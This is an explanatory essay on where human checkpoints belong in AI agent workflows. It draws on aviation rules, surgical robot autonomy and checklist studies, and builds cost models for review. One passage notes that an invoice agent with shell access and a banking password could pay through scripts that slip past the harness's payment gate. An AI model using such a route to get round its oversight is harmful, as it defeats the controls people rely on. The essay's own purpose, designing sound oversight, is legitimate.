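Airline crews also follow rules for particular phases of flight. Since 1981 a US rule has forbidden them to do anything unnecessary for safe operation during critical phases, which are taxiing, take-off, landing, and all other flight below 10,000 feet except cruise. Pilots call this the sterile cockpit rule. It came after accidents such as the one at Charlotte, North Carolina, in 1974, when a crew chatted about politics and second-hand cars during an approach in fog and flew into the ground.

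Accident records support singling out these phases. In Boeing's yearly summaries of airliner accidents, roughly half of fatal accidents happen during final approach and landing, which take up about 4% of a typical flight. A minute of final approach or landing is therefore about 24 times as likely to involve a fatal accident as a minute of the rest of the flight.

That ratio describes where accidents end, which may be far from where they began. A crew can load too little fuel on the ground and run out on approach, much as the invoice agent's mistake at step 31 does no harm until the payment batch. When harm is concentrated in one phase, a barrier there is justified, but reviewers may still have to check earlier phases to find the mistake.

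The sterile cockpit rule removes other demands on the crew's attention rather than adding a check. In its 2003 design standard, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) applies the same thinking to automation, which should not interrupt people when they are busy or at a critical moment. The FAA also warns that badly designed automation adds work during take-off and landing, when pilots are already busy, and removes it in cruise, when they have little to do. An agent makes the same mistake if it asks its clerk about file names while a payment batch is waiting for the clerk's decision. The harness could hold all routine questions until the clerk has decided about the batch.

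Airlines also have a checkpoint like those used for agents, called the stabilised-approach gate, though an aeroplane can't stop at it. By a set height, commonly 1,000 feet above the airport in cloud or 500 feet in clear weather, the aircraft must be on the right path, at the right speed, set up for landing and not sinking too fast. If any condition is not met, the crew should go around, which means abandoning the landing, climbing away and trying again.

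Crews rarely act on this check when an approach fails it, even though the check is well designed. They know the criteria beforehand, can read most of them from instruments, and have practised what to do if the approach fails. The Flight Safety Foundation, an industry body, reported in 2017 that about 3.5 to 4% of approaches were unstable and that crews continued to land in about 97% of those. In 1,000 approaches, 35 to 40 would miss the criteria and about one would end in the go-around that the rule requires.

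Crews who continued may have noticed that the approach was unstable and judged that they could correct it, so the compliance rate doesn't measure how often crews detect the problem. Nearly all of these crews landed safely, and a go-around uses fuel and time and has its own risks. But each safe landing from an unstable approach makes the limit seem more negotiable, and crews can't easily tell which approaches will end badly. These trained pilots continued past the limit even though their own lives were at stake, so a company should not expect a clerk to respect a payment ceiling simply because it is clear and everyone has agreed to it.

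### When there is no time to ask

Some decisions must be made too quickly for anyone to review them. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders. If another aircraft is on course to come too close, the system issues an instruction to climb or descend, typically 15 to 35 seconds before the closest point. If both aircraft have the system, the instructions are coordinated so that one climbs and the other descends. Pilots should begin to respond within about five seconds.

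In most airliners, the collision-avoidance system does the first three stages and the pilot flies the manoeuvre, which is the reverse of an approval. The pilot has no time to check the system's instruction and normally follows it without waiting for the air traffic controller. In 2002, over Überlingen in southern Germany, one crew followed the controller's instruction to descend despite their system's instruction to climb. The other crew followed their system's instruction to descend. The aircraft collided and 71 people died. International rules now explicitly give the system's instruction priority over the controller's.

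People still control such a system, but in advance, by certifying it, settling who has priority and training crews to respond. Under the FAA standard, users should be able to override automation except when they don't have enough time to decide. Some fighter aircraft go further and pull up by themselves when they are about to hit the ground, then return control to the pilot.

An agent's speed does not by itself create this kind of emergency. The invoice agent could pay 212 invoices in a second, but it can wait until the clerk is back from lunch without serious harm. Designers should ask how much harm a delay would do, and for most payments, messages and deletions it would do very little. An exception would be an agent that detects an intruder in the company's network. The company could authorise it beforehand to disconnect a machine, which someone can reconnect later, but require a person's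 approval before it wipes the machine.

### What carries over to agents

The phases of a flight come in a known order, and an altimeter shows when the aircraft has entered a critical one. An agent's phases have no fixed order, so the equivalent of the 10,000-foot threshold is an event that the harness can detect, such as any call to the payment tool. This works only if the agent has no other way to make payments. If it can also run shell commands with the company's banking password, it can make a payment through a script that the harness can't distinguish from an ordinary one.

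The agent's designer mostly faces looser physical limits than an aircraft designer does. An aeroplane on approach has limited fuel and must either land or climb away, while the invoice agent can stop completely with the money still in the account. Running the batch tomorrow, the agent's equivalent of a go-around, does little harm unless a payment deadline is close. The harness can also enforce the gate by holding a batch that breaks a limit until someone with the authority to change the limit has done so. Aircraft designers would have good reason to hesitate before forcing a go-around on a crew who could see something that the instruments did not show.

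Of aviation's practices, training carries over least to AI agents, because few people who supervise agents have anything like a pilot's preparation. Airline pilots rehearse failures in simulators and work in pairs, with one flying while the other monitors. The FAA standard calls for tests with representative users, both when the automation works and when it fails. A company could do something similar by planting errors in practice batches for its clerk. The standard also warns that people can't maintain awareness of a system passively. If so, it would be a mistake to leave the clerk with nothing to do until the payment batch arrives.

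It may also be harder to learn how an agent fails than how an autopilot does. Macnamara (2026) points out that the older systems in this research follow fixed rules and give the same output for the same input, and suggests that people may be especially prone to trust AI too much because it adapts and imitates expert judgement. A pilot can learn the conditions in which an autopilot disconnects, but a clerk who has seen the agent handle ten credit notes correctly has weaker grounds for predicting how it will handle the next one.

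In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) found that showing operators more of what the automation was doing helped them when it controlled single components. They found no such benefit when the automation carried out procedures itself, which is much closer to what an agent does. A company that gives its clerk a readable trace of the agent's work should therefore test whether the clerk catches more errors with it.

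## What surgical robots leave to the surgeon

Surgical robots pose much the same problem as AI agents, except that mistakes can injure a patient rather than damage a company's accounts. An operation consists of many small movements that a surgeon can correct and a few irreversible ones, such as cutting a duct. The engineers who build these robots have had to decide which steps a surgeon still plans, approves or watches.

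### Levels of surgical autonomy

Researchers usually grade the autonomy of surgical robots from 0 to 5, on a scale adapted from the one for self-driving cars. The descriptions below combine those in *Autonomy in Surgical Robotics* (Attanasio, Scaglioni and colleagues) and *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis* (Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues, 2022).

| Level | What the robot does | What the surgeon does |
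|---|---|---|
| 0: no autonomy | Copies the surgeon's hand movements | Controls every motion |
| 1: assistance | Guides or steadies the surgeon's movements | Keeps control throughout |
| 2: task autonomy | Carries out one task, such as a row of stitches | Starts the task and supervises |
| 3: conditional autonomy | Proposes plans and adjusts them locally | Picks or approves a plan |
| 4: high autonomy | Makes medical decisions and carries out a series of tasks | Supervises |
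| 5: full autonomy | Performs the whole operation | Nothing |

Specialists disagree on how to apply the scale. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) puts a robot that mills bone at level 3 because it can generate a plan for the individual patient. *Surgery 4.0* (Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal, 2026) puts such robots at level 4 because they remove bone by themselves once the surgeon has approved the plan. Both descriptions are accurate, but a single number can't express both.

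IEC/TR 60601-4-1, a technical report for makers of medical equipment, avoids this problem. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* (Nagy and Haidegger, 2022) explains that the report describes autonomy through four functions: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring it. A designer can give each function to a person or to the robot. Unlike the four-stage model from aviation, this scheme treats proposing an action, choosing one and monitoring it as separate functions.

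Three surgical robots use people in different ways. The bone-milling robot prepares a knee or hip for an implant. STAR, the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot, sews two ends of intestine together. SRT-H, the Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer, clips and cuts the tubes that hold a gallbladder in place.

| Function | Bone-milling robot | STAR | SRT-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generate | Software, before the operation | Software, during the operation | A model, every three seconds |
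| Select | Surgeon | Operator | The same model |
| Execute | Robot | Robot | Robot |
| Monitor | Surgeon | Operator, plus software that measures tissue movement | The same model, with people able to step in |

Only the bone-milling robot is in clinical use. In a search that ran to December 2023, Lee and colleagues found 49 surgical robots cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Forty-two were at level 1, four at level 2 and three at level 3. The robots at levels 2 and 3 all require the surgeon to review and decide what the robot should do. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026) still lists only work on pigs and pig organs for STAR and SRT-H.

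This division of labour reflects what engineers could build and regulators would accept, not trials of where a surgeon's attention does the most good. Battaglia, Boehm and colleagues (2021) reviewed the field in *Rethinking Autonomous Surgery* and found no study of how a robot's level of autonomy affects patients.

### Milling bone inside an approved plan

Planning software for TSolution One, one of the three level 3 robots, first designs the procedure around the patient's anatomy. The surgeon checks the plan and can reject it. Once the patient is on the table, the surgeon registers the bone by locating points on it so that the software can line up the plan with the body. The robot then mills the programmed shape while the surgeon watches a monitor and the cutting tool.

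Registration is a separate check from approving the plan. Even with a perfect plan, the robot would cut the cavity in the wrong place if the plan were a centimetre out of line with the bone. The alignment also has to last, so in robots of this family a clamp holds the bone still, and if the bone shifts, the robot stops until the surgeon has registered it again. The surgeon can halt the cutting at any time and finish with hand tools.

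Attanasio and colleagues would call this behaviour automatic, because the robot follows a predictable programme and fails if conditions change too much. They reserve "autonomous" for a system that can replan in response to such changes. Predictability helps the supervisor, who knows what the robot should be doing at each moment and can look for departures.

Bone suits this approach because it keeps its shape between the scan and the operation. Soft tissue stretches, slides and moves with the patient's breathing, so a plan made the day before may not fit. For this reason, Attanasio and colleagues describe planning for soft tissue as an open problem.

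### STAR and a plan that has to be renewed

Saeidi and colleagues designed STAR to plan its stitches during the operation. An infrared camera tracks markers on the intestine, and when the tissue is still between breaths, the software generates two suture plans. One spaces the stitches evenly, and the other adds stitches at the corners, where leaks are harder to prevent. The software discards any plan in which the tool would hit the tissue, and the operator chooses from the remaining plans.

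STAR then places a stitch, waits for an assistant to clear the loose thread, pulls the stitch tight and takes new images. If the tissue has moved more than 3 mm from its position in the plan, the software prompts the operator to start a new round of planning and approval. Otherwise it suggests keeping the plan. If a stitch misses, the operator adjusts the tool's position through the control screen and repeats the stitch.

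The team tested this on five samples of artificial bowel. STAR made 118 stitches and placed 83% of them correctly at the first attempt, and the operator made 20 corrections. STAR pulled the needle out and tried again 0.17 times per stitch, compared with 0.44 for surgeons doing the same task with a hand-controlled robot and about one for surgeons using ordinary keyhole instruments. But STAR took 55 minutes on average, compared with 32 for the surgeons with the hand-controlled robot. Replanning and supervision accounted for nearly 20 minutes of the difference.

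Small planning errors, badly positioned tools and shallow stitches were among the causes of these corrections, and all of them can happen while the tissue stays exactly in its planned position. The software's 3 mm check could detect that the plan no longer fitted the bowel, but the operator still had to notice when the robot carried out a fitting plan badly.

An earlier version of STAR, for open surgery, required the operator to monitor each sub-step, and it completed only 57.8% of stitches without adjustment. Between the two versions, the team changed the oversight but also improved the tracking, the planning and the detection of tool failures, so comparing them can't show whether approving a plan works better than checking every step.

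When the researchers moved to four live pigs, they brought back some of the step-by-step checks. The operator had to fine-tune the robot's position before the first stitch and approve each firing of the needle. STAR placed 57 of 86 stitches (66%) correctly at the first attempt, and the operator corrected the other 29. Saeidi and colleagues mention differences in the animals' size, swollen tissue and tools that bent under load, none of which arose with the artificial bowel. A design that needs few corrections in a test environment may need twice as many per step in real use, so a company that tries its invoice agent on tidy sample data may underestimate how much correction it will need.

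All four pigs survived the planned week. The researchers then measured the pressure at which each join leaked, stopping the test at 1.2 pounds per square inch. Two of STAR's joins reached that limit, as did the one a surgeon sewed by hand in a fifth pig. STAR's other two leaked at 0.23 and 0.12. Saeidi and colleagues conclude that the robot could match expert surgeons, but four animals and a single comparison are too few to establish that. An operator who compares each stitch with the plan does not learn how much pressure the finished join will hold.

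### SRT-H and a plan that nobody approves

*SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) works more like a software agent. It uses two models trained on recordings of people operating a surgical robot by hand. Every three seconds, the high-level model takes in recent camera images and outputs an instruction in words, such as "place the second clip on the left tube." If something looks wrong, it outputs a correction instead, such as "move the right gripper away." The low-level model turns the instruction into about two seconds of movement.

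The robot had to grasp the gallbladder, put three clips on one tube, cut it, and do the same to the other tube. Counting the movements back to the starting position, this made 17 tasks. The robot completed all of them without human intervention on eight pig gallbladders that the models had not been trained on. In one video on the project's page, also titled *SRT-H* (2025), the clip applier approaches both tubes at once and the high-level model redirects it to one.

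Eight successes out of eight is encouraging, but the true failure rate could still be high. A robot that failed on 30% of gallbladders would have about a 6% chance of eight successes in a row (0.7⁸). The organs were also outside the body, so the robot didn't have to cope with breathing or bleeding.

People had also done much of the difficult work beforehand. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how the same group prepared the organs for the training recordings. A person first dissected the tissue until both tubes were clearly visible, which surgeons require before they cut either one. The team excluded about 10% of the organs because of abnormal anatomy, such as an artery crossing the duct. A third robot arm then held the tissue still. The eight test organs probably went through the same preparation, in which case people had confirmed that the anatomy suited the robot's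 task before the robot started.

No person had to approve a step during the procedure. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI, the high-level model chose the right next step 97% of the time and recognised whether a correction was needed 95% of the time. It picked the right correction, from 18 possible movements, only 70% of the time. That can be good enough while the gripper is still in the air, because the model can try again three seconds later, but it can't undo a cut to the wrong tube.

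The robot did stop regularly, but only so that a person could load a new clip or exchange the clip applier for scissors. Someone was therefore at the robot's side shortly before each cut and could have checked the clips without adding a stop. People can also correct SRT-H by voice, for example by telling it to move an arm a little to the left. This makes it easy to take over, as long as somebody is watching and sees the mistake in time.

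### A checklist at three points in an operation

All of these checks depend on people using them properly. The best evidence on whether a compulsory pause between phases improves results comes from ordinary surgery. In 2008 the World Health Organization (WHO) introduced a 19-item checklist that the surgical team goes through aloud at three points: before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. The items have definite answers. For example, the team confirms the patient's identity and the site of the operation, and at the end a nurse confirms that the needle and sponge counts are complete.

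In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) tested the checklist in eight hospitals, in countries including Tanzania, India, Britain and the United States. They followed 3,733 patients before the checklist was introduced and 3,955 after. The share of patients who died fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share with complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

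The hospital with the largest fall in complications, from 21.4% to 5.5%, shows one way this could happen. Its teams gave antibiotics at the right time to 30% of the patients who needed them before the checklist, and to 96% afterwards. Wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. A pause can thus help by getting people to do a useful step they might otherwise miss, rather than by helping a reviewer notice an error.

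The improvement at another hospital is harder to explain. Its teams already carried out all six tracked safety measures for 94% of patients, and that figure did not change, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Perhaps introductions and briefings improved teamwork. But the study had no hospitals without the checklist for comparison, so some of the improvement may have had other causes. Haynes and colleagues note that staff may have done better because they knew they were being observed, though the researchers found no difference between operations with and without a researcher in the room.

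A much larger test followed in Ontario, where the province encouraged all its hospitals to adopt checklists and required them to report publicly how often they used the checklists. *Introduction of surgical safety checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan, Saskin and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before adoption with the three months after at 101 hospitals. Deaths, complications, length of stay and readmissions did not improve.

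There was enough data to detect a large drop in deaths. The hospitals performed about 109,000 procedures in the earlier period, with a death rate of 0.71% according to NEJM Journal Watch, or roughly 780 deaths. If the checklist had halved deaths, as it appeared to in 2009, there would have been nearly 400 fewer, a difference far too large for chance to obscure. But the data could easily have failed to reveal a 5% reduction.

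One explanation is that Ontario's hospitals reported checks that their teams had not properly done. Lucian Leape, a patient safety specialist at Harvard, took this view of the study in an editorial excerpted in The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. Patient Safety Solutions' *What’s New in the Patient Safety World* describes a 2012 study that fits this explanation, in which patients did better when the team had completed the whole checklist than when it had completed only part. But teams may skip items in emergencies, when patients are more likely to die anyway, which weakens the comparison.

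Preparation differed as well. In the 2009 study, each hospital had a local leader, learned where its practice fell short and trained its staff with help from the researchers. Patient Safety Solutions cites another study, from 2012, in which the adverse event rate fell from 23.6% in earlier cases to 15.9% with team training alone and 8.2% when the team also used a checklist. Training seems to account for about half of the total reduction, although comparisons with earlier cases are never very reliable.

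Ontario may also have had less to gain, but poor use of the checklist looks like a better explanation. Ontario's death rate was already half that of the 2009 hospitals, and in the richer half of those hospitals the fall in deaths, from 0.9% to 0.6%, could have been chance. But complications in the richer hospitals fell clearly, from 10.3% to 7.1%, and in Ontario even high-risk groups such as elderly patients showed no improvement in mortality. The 2009 figures also probably overstated the checklist's benefit.

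An agent's harness can guarantee that the run stops and that the clerk clicks a button, but not that the clerk looks at the work. Ontario's experience suggests that a high completion rate is almost no evidence that such checkpoints work. The company would do better to require an answer that the clerk has to look up, such as the batch total from the supplier ledger, and to compare it with the agent's figure.

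### When an approved plan can control the work

Approving a bone-milling robot's plan gives the surgeon real control over the robot for three reasons. The plan is geometric, so the surgeon approves an exact shape. The robot's controller confines the cutter to that shape. And instruments can measure how far the bone moves from its registered position. STAR also uses a geometric plan, but it has to measure again after every stitch because the tissue moves. SRT-H has no fixed plan to approve, and it uses a model to assess from camera images whether the procedure is going well.

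Most software agents lack all three properties. The invoice agent's plan might be to pay every invoice that matches an order, which doesn't specify whether a bill matches when the price is 2% higher or when half the goods have arrived. Unless the company restricts its tools, the agent can also take actions outside the plan. And a run's departure from a written plan can't be measured in millimeters, as a robot's 3 mm deviation can, which is part of why plan drift in software agents is hard to detect. Approving such a plan therefore gives the clerk much less control than approving a bone plan gives the surgeon, even if the clerk reads it just as carefully.

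The company can create these properties for part of the task, though. After the matching is done, the agent can turn its plan into a list of payments, each with an account number and an amount. If the clerk approves that list, the harness can refuse any payment that isn't on it and can measure a departure from it as small as one penny.

The list would also need a check like registration. The agent prepared it in a copy of the accounts, and since then a supplier may have cancelled an invoice or a colleague may have paid one by hand. Just before the batch runs, a program could compare the list with the live accounts and send it back to the clerk if any entry had changed. As with STAR, this check has to come after the last point at which the accounts could change, so a comparison made that morning would be too early.

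None of this helps if the approved list is wrong. If the clerk missed the mismatch from step 31, the harness will make that payment as approved.

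## Calculating where a check is worth its cost

The invoice company could stop its agent for a check at almost any point, but each check would take some of the clerk's time. To choose between checks, the company can estimate the value of each one. It multiplies the chance of a fault by the chance that the clerk catches it and by the loss avoided by catching it at that point, then subtracts the clerk's time and the attention taken from later checks.

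value of a check = *p* × *q* × *L* − *t* − *a*

Here *p* is the probability that the work contains a fault when the reviewer sees it, and *q* is the reviewer's catch rate. *L* is the loss avoided, *t* the cost of the reviewer's time and *a* the cost of the lost attention, all in the same unit, such as dollars.

The table applies the formula to two possible checks. The 17% catch rate is what Anthropic's testers achieved early in their sessions. The other figures, including the clerk's cost of $40 an hour, are invented.

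| | One step in the working copy | The payment batch |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a fault (*p*) | 0.5% | 10% |
| Catch rate (*q*) | 17% | 17% |
| Loss avoided (*L*) | $1.33 (two minutes of rework) | $3,000 |
| Expected saving (*pqL*) | $0.001 | $51 |
| Clerk's time (*t*) | $0.22 (20 seconds) | $6.67 (10 minutes) |
| Value before counting attention | −$0.22 | +$44 |

The check on the batch is easily worth its cost even with a poor catch rate, but the check on the working copy costs about 200 times what it saves.

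Fatigue makes the difference larger. If the clerk first approved all 50 steps in the working copy and tired as much as the testers did, the catch rate would drop to about 5% and the expected saving at the batch would fall from $51 to $15. Those 50 approvals would cost $36 in lost attention, or 72 cents each, over three times the cost of the clerk's time. This estimate is probably too high, since fatigue may not explain the testers' whole decline. But a designer who counts only the clerk's time could easily miss the largest cost.

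### Estimating the quantities

The best source for *p* is past runs that someone has checked to find the first mistake. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) shows that people can do this for runs of 20 to 200 steps in software engineering, computer use and science. The error rate per step is the number of runs with a mistake, divided by all the steps up to and including the first mistake (or to the end, if there was none). Later steps don't count, because the agent was already working from something false. If 14 of 20 past runs completed all 50 steps correctly and the other six first went wrong at step 25 on average, the rate is 6 / (14 × 50 + 6 × 25), or about 0.7%.

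Earlier checks reduce *p*, though often by less than expected. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the chance that accepted work is still wrong. If the work has a 10% chance of containing a fault, and the reviewer stops 17% of faulty work and 3% of good work, approved work still has an 8.7% chance of containing a fault. The next reviewer is therefore almost as likely to receive faulty work as the last one was.

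Measuring *q* requires seeded errors, and the result may not hold under other conditions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes skimming as a decision that weighs effort against benefit, so it becomes rational when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote, even for someone who means to be careful. It also cites research in which people checked more when checking took less effort or the consequences of an error were more salient. A clerk who knows that this week's batch contains seeded errors will probably read it more closely than usual.

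A better interface may reduce *t* without raising *q*. In the last of three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people looked for errors made by an agent that operates a computer. With a new interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change.

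*L* is harder to estimate than it looks, because it is the difference in loss between catching the fault now and leaving it until something else catches it. If the clerk finds the step 31 mismatch at step 40, the company avoids some rework, but if nobody finds it until the supplier complains, the company has to recover the money. If the check on the batch would have stopped a wrong payment anyway, the *L* for a check halfway through the matching can't include the whole payment, because crediting both checks with the full amount would count the same loss twice.

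For most companies, *p* and *L* will be rough guesses, perhaps wrong by a factor of ten. The formula is still useful for finding where a check breaks even. With $3,000 at stake and ten minutes of the clerk's time, *p* × *q* needs to be above 0.22%. A company that is sure its *p* × *q* is higher than this doesn't need a better estimate.

When review time is fixed, reviewers have to choose which items to check first. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) scores AI-generated answers by multiplying their risk of being wrong by how easily a reviewer could fix them and by the impact, then dividing by the cost of review. The paper tests this score on 720 answers, half of them wrong, with enough capacity to review 144. Ranking by risk alone and ranking by the score selected almost the same number of wrong answers. But the available evidence could directly correct only about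 43 of the errors selected by risk alone, compared with about 102 of those selected by the score.

The score left more of the severe errors unreviewed because it prioritised wrong numbers, which are easy to fix, over wrong conclusions. That would be a bad choice for checks before a payment, where how easily an error can be fixed matters much less, because the clerk can prevent the loss by refusing a suspicious payment even without knowing the correct amount.

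### A model of checks that save time

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) worked out where to put checks when time is the only consideration. They began by watching eight people use existing agents. Seven were unhappy with checking only at the end, and most dealt with errors in a sequence the researchers call confirm, diagnose, correct, redo.

At a checkpoint, the user checks whether the work so far is right. If it is, the agent continues. If not, the user reviews each step from the last point known to be correct until they find the first wrong one (diagnosis), then tells the agent how to fix it (correction). The agent redoes that step and everything after it. The model assumes that one wrong step spoils all later ones and that the user always recognises an error at a checkpoint.

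Suppose the user has verified everything up to step *i* and the next check comes after step *j*. Call the expected remaining time *T*(*i*, *j*), and let *V*(*i*) be the lowest value of *T*(*i*, *j*) over all possible choices of *j*. Then:

*T*(*i*, *j*) = confirm(*j*) + P(steps *i*+1 to *j* all correct) × *V*(*j*) + Σ P(first error at step *m*) × [diagnose(*i*+1 to *m*) + correct(*m*) + redo(*m* to *j*) + *V*(*m*−1)]

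The sum runs over every step *m* from *i*+1 to *j*. The user always spends time on the confirmation. If the work is correct, the time from *j* onwards remains. If the first error is at step *m*, the user also spends time finding and correcting it, then continues from *m*−1, the last correct step. The formula leaves out the agent's first run through the task because it takes equally long under every schedule. Zhou and colleagues also drop the correction time when they solve the formula, because someone has to correct each error no matter when it is found.

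The formula contains later values of *V*, so the solution starts at the end, where a check is required, and works backwards. At each point it compares all possible next checks and keeps the fastest option.

Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with five steps, which succeed with probabilities of 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. Confirming the work, diagnosing one step and redoing one step each take one unit of time.

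After step 4, only the final check remains, which takes one unit. There is a 15% chance that step 5 is wrong, in which case diagnosing and redoing it take two units and the user must repeat the final check, with the same chance of an error. So *V*(4) = 1 + 0.15 × (2 + *V*(4)), which gives 1.53.

After step 3, the user could check after both step 4 and step 5, or wait and check only after step 5. Checking after both steps takes an expected 2 × 1.53 = 3.06 units. If the user waits, there is a 27.75% chance that at least one of the two steps is wrong, and the repair takes three units in either case. The user then resumes from after step 3 if step 4 was wrong (15%), or from after step 4 if only step 5 was wrong (12.75%). The expected time with waiting is therefore *V*(3) = 1 + 0.2775 × 3 + 0.15 × *V*(3) + 0.1275 × 1.53, which gives *V*(3) = 2.39, so waiting is better than checking after both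 steps.

Continuing back to the start gives the full schedule.

| Last verified point | Best next check | Expected remaining time |
|---|---|---|
| Start | After step 2 | 7.5 |
| After step 1 | After step 3 | 5.5 |
| After step 2 | After step 5 | 3.2 |
| After step 3 | After step 5 | 2.4 |
| After step 4 | After step 5 | 1.5 |

(The paper gives the best next checks as 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 5, which agrees with this table if its starting points are numbered from one.)

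If nothing goes wrong, the user checks twice, after steps 2 and 5. This takes an expected 7.5 units of time, compared with 9.0 for checking after every step and 9.7 for checking only at the end. The first check comes right after the two least reliable steps, before the agent builds on them. The second row matters only after an error. If step 2 turns out to be wrong, the user is back at step 1 and should next check after step 3.

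### What happened with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule against checking only at the end. The 48 participants, recruited from a university community, supervised simulated agents that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. Simulating the agents let the researchers control how long each step took and where the errors occurred. The tasks had 8 to 16 steps, and the researchers calculated the schedules by assuming that 7% to 12.5% of steps would fail. Each participant did every kind of task with both methods of checking, with different content but the error in the same place.

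Average time fell 13.54%, from 264.7 seconds to 228.9, and 39 of the 48 preferred the intermediate checks. The benefit depended heavily on where the error was.

| Position of the error | Change in time with intermediate checks |
|---|---|
| Early | about −29% |
| Middle | about −2% |
| Late | +4.5% |

This is what the model predicts. An early check catches an early error before the agent has done much work that would need redoing, but if the error comes late, the user has already spent time confirming correct work.

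The average probably overstates the saving in ordinary use, because every run in the comparison contained an error. Participants also had one run without errors, to stop them expecting an error every time, but it was not part of the comparison. At the assumed error rates, about a third of real runs would have no error, and intermediate checks would only add time to those runs. But some real runs would have several errors, which would favour checking more often.

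The agent's running time made up 78% of the measured time, and supervision made up the rest, with 13% for confirmation and 9% for diagnosis. The user loses all of the running time only if they sit and wait. A clerk who does other work while the agent reruns 20 steps loses much less, so a company should count redo time at its actual cost.

The model's assumption that users recognise every error is also too optimistic. In the first of the three studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, people who read an agent's steps missed small errors that mattered.

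The experiment by Zhou and colleagues also shows why a company should measure *p* instead of relying on intuition. Many participants thought shopping was trivial and would need few checks, but agents often failed at it.

### When one midway check pays

The model gives a rule of thumb for whether to add a halfway check to a task that already has a final one. Suppose the task has *n* similar steps, each with a small chance *e* of going wrong. Confirming takes *c* seconds, diagnosing takes *d* seconds per step, and redoing takes *r* seconds per step.

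The chance of an error in the first half is about *ne*/2. A midway check catches it before the agent runs the other *n*/2 steps, which saves *nr*/2 seconds of redoing. The chance of an error in the second half is also about *ne*/2. The midway check can't catch that one, but the user can begin the diagnosis at the midpoint, which saves *nd*/2 seconds. The total expected saving is:

(*ne*/2) × (*nr*/2) + (*ne*/2) × (*nd*/2) = *n*²*e*(*d* + *r*)/4

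The check pays if this is more than *c*, so the error rate per step has to exceed:

*e* > 4*c* / (*n*²(*d* + *r*))

For a task of 16 steps, with 10 seconds to confirm and 15 seconds per step to diagnose and redo, the threshold is 40/3,840, or about 1%. Zhou and colleagues got a consistent result when they varied the agent's accuracy in a calculation for a 16-step image-editing task. They assumed 10 seconds to confirm, 3 to diagnose and 10 to redo, which gives a threshold of 1.2%. At an error rate of 1%, just below that threshold, the best schedule had only the final check.

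The confirmation time *c* should be the time the extra check adds overall. Checking more often makes each check shorter, because the user has less to look at. In the experiment, the average confirmation took 38% less time with intermediate checks. If two checks of 25 invoices take the clerk only slightly longer than one check of 50, then *c* is the time it takes to switch to the task and back.

The rule also assumes that the midway check catches every error. If the reviewer catches only a fraction *q* of errors, the threshold is roughly 1/*q* times as high, as long as the final check still works. With a reviewer who catches only 17% of errors, a midway check would save time only if the agent failed on more than about 6% of its steps.

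### Better agents, longer tasks and large losses

As agents improve, a midway check eventually takes more time than it saves. In the 16-step task, a ten-second check saves about 19 seconds if the agent errs on 2% of its steps, but only about 5 seconds if it errs on 0.5%.

Agents are already much better than the ones Zhou and colleagues had in mind. According to *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 completes 83.5% of the tasks in an earlier test of computer use, which take about 30 steps each. If any wrong step ruins a task, the error rate is roughly 0.6% per step, less than a tenth of the lowest rate in the experiment.

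But people give better agents longer tasks, and the threshold falls with the square of the length. With the same 10 and 15 seconds as before:

| Steps in the task | Error rate above which a midway check pays |
|---|---|
| 16 | 1.0% |
| 30 | 0.3% |
| 50 | 0.1% |
| 300 | 0.003% |

At 0.6%, a midway check would not be worthwhile in a 16-step task but still would be in a 30-step one. The new tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* take leading agents more than 300 steps on average, and agents complete almost none of the longest ones, even though they do much of the work correctly. Intermediate checks are therefore becoming obsolete only for tasks of a fixed length, and even there they remain worthwhile if a program can do them at almost no cost.

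This model assumes the agent can redo any action, so irreversible actions need a different calculation. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this. They suggest adding money and risk to the cost of redoing an action, and requiring checks before high-stakes actions however accurate the agent is.

The general formula already allows for such losses. Ignoring attention, a check is worthwhile when *p* is greater than *t*/(*qL*). For the payment batch, with $3,000 at risk, the clerk's ten minutes are worthwhile if more than about 1 batch in 75 contains such an error. With $100,000 at risk, 1 in 2,500 is enough. Over the 50 steps leading up to the batch, that is an error rate of less than 0.001% per step, less than a hundredth of the threshold for a midway check in a task of that length. A check on a large batch could therefore still be worthwhile even if the agent became far too reliable to justify midway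 checks.

The size of the loss matters as well as its permanence. If the agent is very reliable and an email to a supplier can do at most $20 of harm, having the clerk read each one may not be worth it, even though nobody can unsend an email.

### Spacing several checks

A long task might justify more than one intermediate check. By the same reasoning, the best number of steps between checks is √(2*c*/(*e*(*d* + *r*))). With a 1% error rate and the same times as above, that is about 12 steps. Cutting the error rate to a quarter of that doubles the interval.

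Zhao and colleagues derive a similar rule for agents whose work is checked by a program. When a check fails, the agent returns to the previous check and repeats every step since, and the best interval is about √(*c*/*e*), with *c* measured in steps. They tested the rule on GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, using chains of 16 arithmetic steps. The model got about 4.9% of the steps wrong. They counted each check as 1, 4 or 16 steps of work and correctly predicted that, of the intervals they tried, 4, 8 and 16 steps respectively would take the least total work. The checker never made a mistake, so the result supports the arithmetic but doesn't show how well human checkers would do.

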